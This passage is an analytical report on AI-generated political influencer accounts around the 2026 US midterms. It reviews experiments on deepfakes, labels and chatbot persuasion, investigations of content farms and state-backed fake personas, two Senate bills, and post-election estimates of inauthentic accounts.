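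Viewers in both countries found the fakes much less believable than genuine speeches, but their opinion of the politician still fell, especially among the politician's own supporters. Fact-checks made viewers doubt the videos more but did not restore the politician's reputation. Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week. Petrova gives no effect sizes, so the drop could have been large or barely noticeable.

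This finding applies less well to invented supporters. The deepfakes changed how viewers felt about the speaker but not their wider political beliefs. For example, a fake video of Pelosi praising the Capitol riot did not make Americans view the riot more favorably. An AI influencer is not a real person, so viewers' feelings about her have no direct effect on how they vote. Only her message could affect votes, and the deepfakes' messages did not persuade viewers in the experiment. The finding applies better to the platinum-blonde avatar who accused Gavin Newsom of corruption, because he is a real person whose reputation could suffer. Even then, the avatar described his supposed crimes instead of appearing to show them.

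A talking face may also add less than it seems to. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* describes an Irish experiment in which people were given invented scandals about politicians as audio, video or plain text. The deepfakes may have done no better than the text. If that holds for avatars, their faces matter mainly because they stop people from scrolling past.

In the largest recent field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 registered voters to different versions of a chatbot they had built. For eight weeks in August and September 2026, one version quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Some people with an unmodified chatbot instead had one openly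 persuasive conversation at the end.

The eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no vote, the researchers estimated a shift of 1 percentage point from the quiet persuasion and 21 from the open conversation. The 1-point shift was too small to distinguish from zero.

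This is partly because the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. Only 60% of the people in the quiet group ever had a conversation that mentioned it. Even if all the change came from them, the average effect on each was only about 0.057 standard deviations.

An AI influencer can bring up Trump immediately instead of waiting for an opening. In most other ways it is at a disadvantage to the chatbot, because it has only a few seconds, gives everyone the same speech and cannot answer objections. Velez and colleagues also chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm opinions about it, whereas almost all of them have firm opinions about Trump. The open conversation is therefore a poor guide to what an avatar could do, and anyone who cites the large effects of AI persuasion in this context is probably citing the wrong experiment. Those effects would be more relevant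 if an operator used a chatbot to answer the influencer's private messages.

None of these results covers behaviour. In experiments with 14,779 people, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that chatbots could get people to act, for example by signing real petitions. They found no correlation between the chatbots' effects on attitudes and their effects on actions. A tiny effect on opinion therefore doesn't rule out an effect on turnout, which is perhaps the most plausible effect of an avatar on people who already support Trump. But these experiments, too, used conversations, and the avatars in the press reports mostly asked for comments and follows, not votes.

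### Do AI labels help?

Daniel Schiff told Reuters that research has found that disclaimers do not stop false advertisements from persuading voters. Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments support a weaker version of this claim. In the second experiment, the video showed a fictional local official admitting to a bribe. The specific warning told participants that the video they were about to watch was a deepfake, while the generic warning only reminded them that deepfakes exist. The table shows the share of participants who concluded from the video that the person was guilty.

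| Video | Warning | Official took a bribe | Influencer ate meat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | None | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Fake | Generic | 62.5% | Not tested |
| Fake | Specific | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Real | None | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| Real | Generic | 82.1% | Not tested |
| Real | Specific (and false) | 65.8% | 78.9% |

The specific warning clearly helped, but about half of the viewers still relied on a video they had just been told was fake. Some did not believe the warning. Only 60% of those warned about the AI-made influencer said the video was a deepfake. Among those who did believe it, half still thought she had eaten the burger. The fictional set-up may exaggerate this, since people watching a film judge a character by what he does on screen even though they know he is played by an actor.

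*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments from late 2023 that tested labels on real misleading images with 7,579 Americans. Labels of various kinds reduced belief in a post's claim by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. A plain "AI-generated" label reduced it by 0.14 in the first, and a label with an added warning that the image could mislead people reduced it by 0.34 in the second.

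Labels that only identified a post as AI-generated had little effect on whether people said they would share it, like it or otherwise engage with it. This is probably the more important result for AI influencers. A label may affect viewers' beliefs about an influencer more than it did their beliefs about news images, because it contradicts the main deception, that she is a real person. But her operator depends on engagement, and likes from people who have seen the label still count.

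Labels have even less effect on political arguments. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a survey experiment with a representative sample of British adults. The labels lowered the perceived accuracy of a text and interest in the policy it described, but had no significant effect on support for the policy. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* describes a similar result for short policy messages in an online experiment. This makes sense, because the merit of a policy argument doesn't depend on whether a machine wrote it. That reasoning applies less well to the statement "I'm a Trump voter from Texas", which is false if the voter doesn't exist.

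All of this assumes that viewers see a label, and the Times found none on the accounts it reviewed. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) audited how Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube label AI content. The platforms labelled 61% of the AI content the researchers uploaded with standard hidden markers of its origin intact. They labelled only 33% of the deepfakes that experts had identified in sensitive areas such as elections and public health. Those deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

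### The case for a small effect

The sceptics have the better evidence on persuasion and considerable evidence on reach. In November 2025, Graphika reviewed nine AI-enabled influence campaigns, mostly linked to Russia or China, and found that AI had made them faster and bigger but not much better. Their presenters moved stiffly, and their texts were full of mistakes. Posts from Doppelgänger, a Russian operation that imitates news websites, often got no genuine engagement except from people who were already pro-Kremlin.

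Shadow Play, one of Graphika's cases, was a network of at least 30 YouTube channels that praised China. It collected 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers, but some of its videos had no comments, and fake accounts had probably written many of the comments on others. If bots also inflated the pro-Trump avatars' engagement, a few hundred thousand views could represent far fewer people.

People can see a post without liking or replying to it, so low engagement does not prove that nobody saw it. Graphika notes that posts from CopyCop, another Russian operation, received minimal engagement, but that the French agency VIGINUM considered the operation very visible.

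The Canadian evidence is harder to dismiss as a set of badly run campaigns because it covers a whole election conversation. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* examined 187,778 posts from the week around the vote and classified 5.86% of the images as deepfakes. Politically harmful deepfakes received just 0.12% of all views on X. In a test, the detector missed about 22% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the real images. Correcting for both errors raises the share of deepfakes only to about 6.6%, so these errors probably don't explain the low figures.

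A bigger problem is that the researchers studied still images on X, Bluesky and Reddit, while GRAIL and the Times found most of their AI influencers on TikTok, where posts are mainly video and reach strangers more easily. Generators also improved considerably in the following year. And the researchers found one exception to the pattern of low reach. Realistic fabricated images, though fairly rare, drew more views than most other political deepfakes, and AI influencers are nearly always realistic.

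Graphika's review has a similar limit. Unlike a state-backed operator, who gets paid whether or not anyone watches, a student selling subscriptions earns nothing without an audience, so he has a reason to keep adjusting his posts until he finds one.

The best reason to expect little change in votes is probably that most of the avatars address people who already support Trump. The posts could make these supporters more enthusiastic, or give them a false idea of how many young women share their politics, but the experiments so far suggest that such effects are small. An effect on a very close House race remains possible, as it does for almost anything that reaches a few thousand voters, but there is no good evidence that AI influencers had one.

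### Does it matter that the operators want money?

If Daniel Schiff is right that these accounts are run for profit, voters have some grounds for relief. People who run them for money have no reason to concentrate on marginal districts or to save a false story for the last weekend of the campaign, and they will drop politics once something else pays better. Platforms can also discourage them by cutting off their income, which would not deter a foreign government.

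Viewers, however, see the post but not its creator's motive, so a clip can mislead them just as much whether the creator wanted a Republican Congress or money. Profit may even make the content worse, because operators repeat whatever gets a reaction, and false accusations get many. The clip about Newsom reached the president's followers regardless of why it was made.

Accounts run for profit can also serve political ends. Graphika found accounts on X that posted for and against China, and in favour of Russia, the Iranian opposition and India's ruling party. It concluded that a commercial operator was probably working for several clients at once. If someone builds an audience of Trump supporters to sell them T-shirts, a campaign might want to rent that audience, and the owner may be willing to rent it to any campaign.

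Some of the harm is unrelated to elections. People pay for the attention of a woman who does not exist, or give their details to a fraudulent shop. These losses are easier to demonstrate than any effect on the vote, and a profit motive makes them more likely.

Platforms can learn a lot about how to respond from the operators' motive, but voters can learn little from it about how much they are being misled. Daniel Schiff, who described the motive to AFP, did not argue otherwise, and it would be a mistake to read his description as reassurance. His forecast is also difficult to check because he did not say how many accounts already existed, and nobody can count how many operators have a given motive.

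### When warnings spread doubt

Jackson Schiff's advice to expect such content is sensible, but warnings of this kind have a drawback. In Clark and Lewandowsky's bribery experiment, a generic reminder that deepfakes exist lowered viewers' confidence in the official's guilt even when the video was real, from 2.18 to 1.49 on a scale from −3 to +3. The reminder did not make viewers significantly more likely to call the video a deepfake, but they apparently became less willing to rely on what they had seen.

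The reminder lowered the figure for the fake video from 2.14 to 0.73, about twice the drop for the real one. That would be encouraging if the warning made viewers look more carefully, but the groups had about 40 people each and the difference between real and fake was not statistically significant. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding generic warnings. That seems too strong a conclusion from one small experiment, especially since a sentence in a newspaper is milder than a notice shown just before a video.

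Labels can have a similar side effect. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe false claims, as intended. But participants also became more sceptical of true claims with labelled images and more receptive to false claims with ordinary photographs. They seem to have treated a missing label as a sign of truth. This is risky because two-thirds of the deepfakes in Rijsbosch and colleagues' audit had no platform label.

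Many people already doubt real footage. Viewers in Sarfraz and colleagues' experiment mistook 36% of the genuine clips for AI. Such doubt helps politicians who want to dismiss real evidence as fake, a benefit known as the liar's dividend, which the GRAIL directors had studied. Invented supporters might similarly lead opponents to dismiss real young conservatives as AI. That accusation would be easy to make and hard to disprove, though no experiment appears to have measured this effect.

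Naming the dozen accounts GRAIL had found would have avoided some of this, because followers could have learned that a particular woman was invented without becoming suspicious of everyone else. But the lab would have needed to be very sure of its list. When Clark and Lewandowsky falsely told people that the real bribery video was a deepfake, the share who relied on it fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. A real Trump supporter wrongly listed by GRAIL would have had similar difficulty convincing people that she existed.

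## June to November 2026: what followed up to the election

Daniel Schiff told AFP in May that he expected more AI-generated political messaging as the election approached, and that profit would be the main reason for creating AI influencers. Nobody appears to have tested the first prediction by repeating the spring searches in the autumn, on the same platforms and with similar effort, so it is unknown whether pro-Trump AI influencers became more common between April and November.

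GRAIL does not appear to have published a later count or a paper on AI influencers. *Liberal Arts In The News* (2026), Purdue University's summer round-up of press coverage, includes Jackson Schiff's interview with Utah Public Radio and Daniel Schiff's remarks to Reuters, but both date from the spring. The October and November headlines in Purdue University's *Research News* (2026) are about books, a fellowship and a grant of over $2 million to study safeguards of liberal democracy. The lab may still be preparing a count or paper, since six months is a short time in academic publishing.

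It is also unclear whether TikTok finished removing the 304 accounts. The company told The New York Times in April that it was removing them, but no public confirmation has surfaced. YouTube did not say how many of Eric Nelson's nine channels it closed, and Meta mentioned no removals, so the accounts GRAIL tracked on Instagram and Facebook may have stayed up.

Outsiders cannot check any of this because nobody published the account names. Even if they had the names, a missing page would prove little, because the operator might have deleted or renamed the account, or started again elsewhere with the same clips.

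### One face on 154 channels

Graphika's *Pundit by Prompt*, published on 21 July, is the closest to a follow-up search, but Sadek and Turner were looking for AI-made commentators rather than AI-made voters. In May and June they found over 150 accounts and channels that used a recurring set of invented personas to discuss world affairs, finance, technology, and gold and silver. They also found at least 140 other YouTube channels with deepfakes of real commentators, such as the broadcaster Rachel Maddow and the retired colonel Douglas Macgregor.

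One invented persona appeared on 154 channels, so a count of accounts would include it 154 times. There were not many more accounts with invented personas than that, so this one may have been on nearly all of them. Viewers had seen it in so many cheaply made videos about silver and investment that they turned it into a meme.

The politics were also different. Sadek and Turner described much of the commentary as factual and unbiased, with a recurring anti-Western and pro-China theme. The personas spoke English, French, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish, and one Korean video was about the price of silver, which has little to do with control of Congress. The study shows that people were using the same technique on a large scale well outside Trump's movement, but it does not confirm that campaign messaging increased.

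Most of the channels dated from 2026, but a few went back as far as 2007. Some had deleted their old videos and switched to a new subject or persona. Perhaps the operators had bought or revived disused channels because they look more established than new ones. Daniel Schiff had said that the AI soldier accounts were often new, but a researcher who relied on account age would miss these repurposed channels.

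Most of the YouTube videos carried a label saying that their content was altered or synthetic. Sadek and Turner saw no such labels on the other platforms. Viewers still subscribed to the labelled channels, and some left comments and questions for the personas, as would be expected from the labelling experiments. But nobody compared the same videos with and without a label, so the labels may have put off some viewers, who then didn't subscribe or comment.

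Labels did not protect the YouTube channels from removal either. By the time Graphika published, over 200 of them were gone, and the reasons listed in public notices included breaches of YouTube's rules. Those channels made up about two-thirds of everything Sadek and Turner found, and a larger share of the YouTube channels. Their removal is much better documented than TikTok's removals.

Sadek and Turner could not identify the operators but thought shared production tools were likely. The pro-China theme might mean a government was involved, but a commercial operator would also repeat it if it drew viewers.

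### Real faces and machine-written scripts

Reporters got much closer to an operator in Semafor's investigation of 2 September, though the presenters in that case were real people. In August, Semafor's Max Tani had written about YouTube channels with AI narration, and sometimes AI avatars, that falsely reported shops and factories closing in California. Jeremy Carrasco and Mason Broxham of Riddance AI, a company that tracks AI-made content, then pointed out that he had missed about a dozen channels that used similar scripts but had people read them, apparently to avoid YouTube's AI labels.

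Those channels had drawn over 45 million views and 90,000 comments in a few months. Their titles usually paired a Democrat's name with a verb in capital letters. One video's title suggested that New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, was panicking over hotel closures, but the script made the opposite claim.

Riddance first linked the channels because they repeated the same material. Seven accounts used the phrase "here's the part that should stop you cold", and ten used the same piece of music. As with the pro-Trump avatars, this could have been the work of one business or of several people copying each other. But Semafor then found an internal dashboard, bearing the name Casgains, that tracked several of the channels under the label "anti-Dem". Casgains is a business run by Caleb Chan, a recent graduate. The actor who played "William" said he made the videos as paid advertisements and named Casgains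 as the broker. Chan's businesses had also advertised for news presenters, in one case offering $26 a video.

Chan replied that his company, Virelox, was an independent publisher with over 50 staff that accepted no political clients and used no AI avatars. Most of this is compatible with Semafor's findings. It found no campaign paying for the videos, and Tani concluded that Chan wanted a large audience and the money it brought. This is the best evidence for Daniel Schiff's view of the motive, though it concerns a different kind of account.

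An actor at $26 costs roughly nine to 26 times as much as the $1 to $3 that Zuhair Lakhani estimated for an avatar clip, though the comparison is rough because the actors' videos were probably longer. If Riddance is right about why the channels used people, their owners thought avoiding an AI label was worth paying for. A stricter labelling rule might then push some operators to hire actors without making the scripts any more accurate.

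A presenter called "Felmon" moved from an anti-Trump channel to New York Reports, a pro-Trump channel that had previously used AI voices and avatars. One of his anti-Trump videos drew about 129,000 views, but fewer of his later videos became popular, and the channel stopped posting in May. A few weeks later, the same bearded man appeared on New York Reports, attacking Democrats daily.

Someone who cares more about views than politics would be expected to switch sides after views fall, but the person who visibly switched was an actor, who could work for two employers. Chan said he had no connection with New York Reports and did not know who ran it. The case is good evidence that a hired actor can serve either side, but weaker evidence about what the owners wanted.

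The dashboard also included a breakdown of the audience, which the Times and GRAIL never had for their accounts. For the channel of a persona named Victoria Foster, 85% of viewers were American, 80% were men and 80% were over 55, most of them over 65. Three other channels had nearly the same profile. These viewers resemble Emily Hart's first admirers. Older Americans vote at higher rates than younger ones, so a business with no interest in the election was reaching some of the people most likely to vote. It mostly showed them attacks on a party they probably already disliked, and two of its main targets, Mamdani and Governor Gavin Newsom of California, were not on the ballot.

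Chan had written on X that he lost 95% of his channels in January, but that the business was diversified enough to survive such setbacks. If this is true, TikTok may have done little lasting damage to the people behind the 304 accounts, even if it removed them all.

The same business model did well outside politics. EU DisinfoLab, which monitors disinformation in Europe, highlighted a study that checked examples of AI-generated posts about the football World Cup in seven countries. The researchers thought platform payments were the main incentive. Many of the accounts also linked to sites such as OnlyFans, much as Foster's profile had.

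### Governments and campaigns in the autumn

Some invented people were backed by a government. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes an operation that OpenAI reported in October. Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to create seven imaginary journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories under their names in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. These personas didn't need followers because they relied on real outlets for readers. Methods for finding AI influencers rely on profiles and posting habits, so they would probably have missed these personas.

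Graphika reported another case shortly before the vote. According to ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026), a long-running Chinese influence campaign was using accounts that posed as American voters. The woman in the MAGA hat involved the same pretence but a different sponsor, and an ordinary user would have trouble telling the two kinds of account apart.

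The operations attributed to Russia instead used the identities of real people. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people to malign Senate* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes videos that misused real names and photographs to attack two Democratic Senate candidates. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026) covers fake celebrities who urged people not to vote for Democrats. Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, blamed Russia for a campaign to discredit candidates. Unlike the avatars in the Times's report, these operations named candidates and told people how to vote.

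Nobody has publicly linked any of these governments to the accounts that GRAIL or the Times found. The cases are compatible with Daniel Schiff's forecast, since he called profit the main motive, not the only one. But it is hard to compare the number of commercial and state-backed personas, because intelligence services try to avoid leaving the kind of evidence that businesses do, such as casting calls and a searchable dashboard.

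AI-made campaign advertisements drew more attention in the autumn than any of these personas. Researchers at Wesleyan University counted over 200 such ads, more than 80% of them from Republican candidates or allied groups, Truthout's Walker reported. The ads usually had a known sponsor and a real opponent who could object.

Chatbots gave voters little help in checking whether a suspicious face was AI-generated. Ahmed and his colleagues at the Brennan Center, a policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August. The chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves.

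### A letter and two bills

Representative Kevin Mullin, a Democrat whose California district includes Meta's headquarters, and 18 other House members wrote to Mark Zuckerberg in mid-August. His office's *Lawmakers Raise Concerns Around Social Media Deepfakes, Meta’s Rollback of Election Safeguards* (2026) lists their complaints, including that Meta had ended its third-party fact-checking programme and shifted more of its risk reviews to AI systems.

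Mullin cited Emily Hart as an example of a fake influencer and complained that she had collected thousands of subscribers before Instagram "finally" removed her. Instagram had banned her within about two months. Her Facebook page lasted longer and would have been a better example of slow enforcement. According to Jackson (2026), in *Bay Area Lawmakers Call Meta’s Content Moderation ‘Inadequate’ Ahead of 2026 Midterms*, the letter also credited her with millions of views. That figure seems to come from her creator.

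The lawmakers asked nine questions. Several would apply to an unpaid, invented supporter run from abroad:

- how Meta enforces Facebook's real-name policy and prevents fake accounts on Instagram and Threads
- what unpaid Facebook pages must disclose about who controls them, and whether Meta verifies it
- how Meta handles AI-generated political content that is not advertising, and how long removal takes on average

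Good answers would have filled some of the largest gaps in what GRAIL and the Times could learn. Mullin set a deadline of 18 September, but a letter from individual members of Congress does not oblige a company to answer or change anything. Meta gave KQED no comment when the letter came out, and it is unclear whether the company later replied to Mullin.

Aisha Wahab, a California state senator who was planning a complaint about suspicious accounts in a congressional race, told Jackson that campaigns "can't be cyber investigators" and that finding coordinated fake accounts was Meta's job.

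Senator Adam Schiff announced two bills on 27 July. Tani (2026), in *Senate Democrat's new bills would restrict AI-powered ads and paid influencers*, traces them to two California primaries. Tom Steyer's campaign for governor had paid news influencers, some of them hundreds of thousands of dollars. Spencer Pratt's campaign for mayor of Los Angeles had relied partly on AI-generated video ads, though neither case involved invented voters.

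The AI Ads Act would expand the existing ban on fraudulently misrepresenting candidates and political committees to cover AI-made content. The ban would apply to anyone who falsely claims to act for a candidate or committee, including a fictitious committee, and would no longer require that the falsehood damage another candidate or party. *Sen. Schiff, Rep. Khanna Reintroduce Landmark Bill to Combat Fraudulent AI Generated* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026) lists these changes.

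A typical AI influencer would fall outside the bill. A fake persona who says she voted for Trump and wants new friends does not claim to speak for him or his campaign. The bill might cover a persona who solicited money for an invented committee, much as "Amandine Le Pen", the fake niece, asked for donations in France. Even then, American authorities would have to find the operator and have a way to punish someone in another country.

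The second bill, the PAID Act, would require people to disclose clearly when a candidate or political committee has paid them for a post. The Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Schiff Introduces Bill to Improve Transparency of Paid Influencers Promoting Political Campaigns* (2026) presents the bill as holding influencers to the standards for other political advertising. Tani explains that the bill addresses a gap, because the Federal Trade Commission has often acted against unlabelled product advertising on social media, but political posts fall under the Federal Election Commission, whose rules are looser.

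This bill would not cover unpaid supporters, real or invented. If a campaign secretly hired a foreign content farm, the farm would have to add a disclaimer, and investigators could at least pursue the campaign in the United States. Craig Holman of Public Citizen, which supports the bill, complained that foreign governments also pay influencers to repeat propaganda. According to Schiff's office, the bill covers only payments from candidates and political committees, so it would not solve that problem.

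Neither bill is known to have moved beyond its introduction. Dale Leal (2026) reported in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* on 24 October that no federal rules governed AI in politics, so the AI Ads Act had not become law by then. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless Congress passes them first. Schiff's 2024 version of the AI Ads Act lapsed in the same way.

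### After the vote

A week after the election, *Inauthentic social media activity sought to sow distrust in midterms, report finds* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported Cyabra's estimate that 18.7% of posts on X about five races on Election Day came from inauthentic accounts. Cyabra sells fake-account detection. A week earlier, WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media, how often is* (2026) had covered a company's similar study of the race for governor of Georgia. Both figures measure something different from GRAIL's count of a dozen accounts, though they look much larger.

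| Finder | What it counted | Result | Must there be an AI-made person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | Pro-Trump accounts on TikTok, Instagram and Facebook | About a dozen | Yes |
| The New York Times | TikTok accounts sharing AI-made pro-Trump posts | At least 304 | Yes |
| Sadek and Turner | Accounts and channels with AI personas or deepfakes | Over 300 | Yes |
| Company cited by WSB-TV | Replies on X in the Georgia race, at peak periods | Up to 1 in 4 | No |
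| Cyabra | Posts on X about five races on Election Day | 18.7% | No |

An inauthentic account is one whose owner hides or misrepresents who runs it. Its profile picture may be a cartoon or a stolen photograph, and a person may write every word. Companies that look for these accounts generally judge them by their behaviour, such as when they were created, how often they post and whether they repeat each other. Emily Hart, a single account whose captions were written by a person, might have passed such a test.

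Cyabra's sample would also have left out most of the AI influencers described in the spring, because they posted on platforms other than X. Even if their operators had copied the clips to X, a search for posts about particular races would probably have missed them, because the clips named no candidates.

The 18.7% figure is also a share of posts, and the share of accounts could be much smaller. If inauthentic accounts posted five times as often as genuine ones, they would make up only about 4.4% of accounts. The Georgia figure covers replies, which are easier to produce in bulk, and "as many as" 1 in 4 describes the worst periods, including the week of a debate.

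Detection errors could also distort the figure. Suppose inauthentic accounts wrote 10% of the posts, and a detector caught 90% of these but wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine ones. It would report that 18% of posts were inauthentic, and half of the flagged posts would be from real people. These error rates are invented, and Cyabra's may be much lower, but without knowing them, nobody can say how close 18.7% is to the truth. Cyabra also sells protection from fake accounts, so it has little reason to choose a cautious definition.

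The Georgia study found potentially inauthentic accounts targeting both candidates, and hundreds of accounts that showed signs of coordination. These findings can help a campaign understand the replies it receives, but they do not show how many voters saw those replies or changed their minds.

Open Measures, which makes tools for tracking harmful content, published *After the Vote* on 24 November. Jared Holt, a researcher at the company, concluded from its monitoring that the results had raised tensions in online political communities but had not led to disruptive activity. This is some reassurance about unrest, but monitoring what people post after an election cannot show if an AI influencer affected whether or how they voted.
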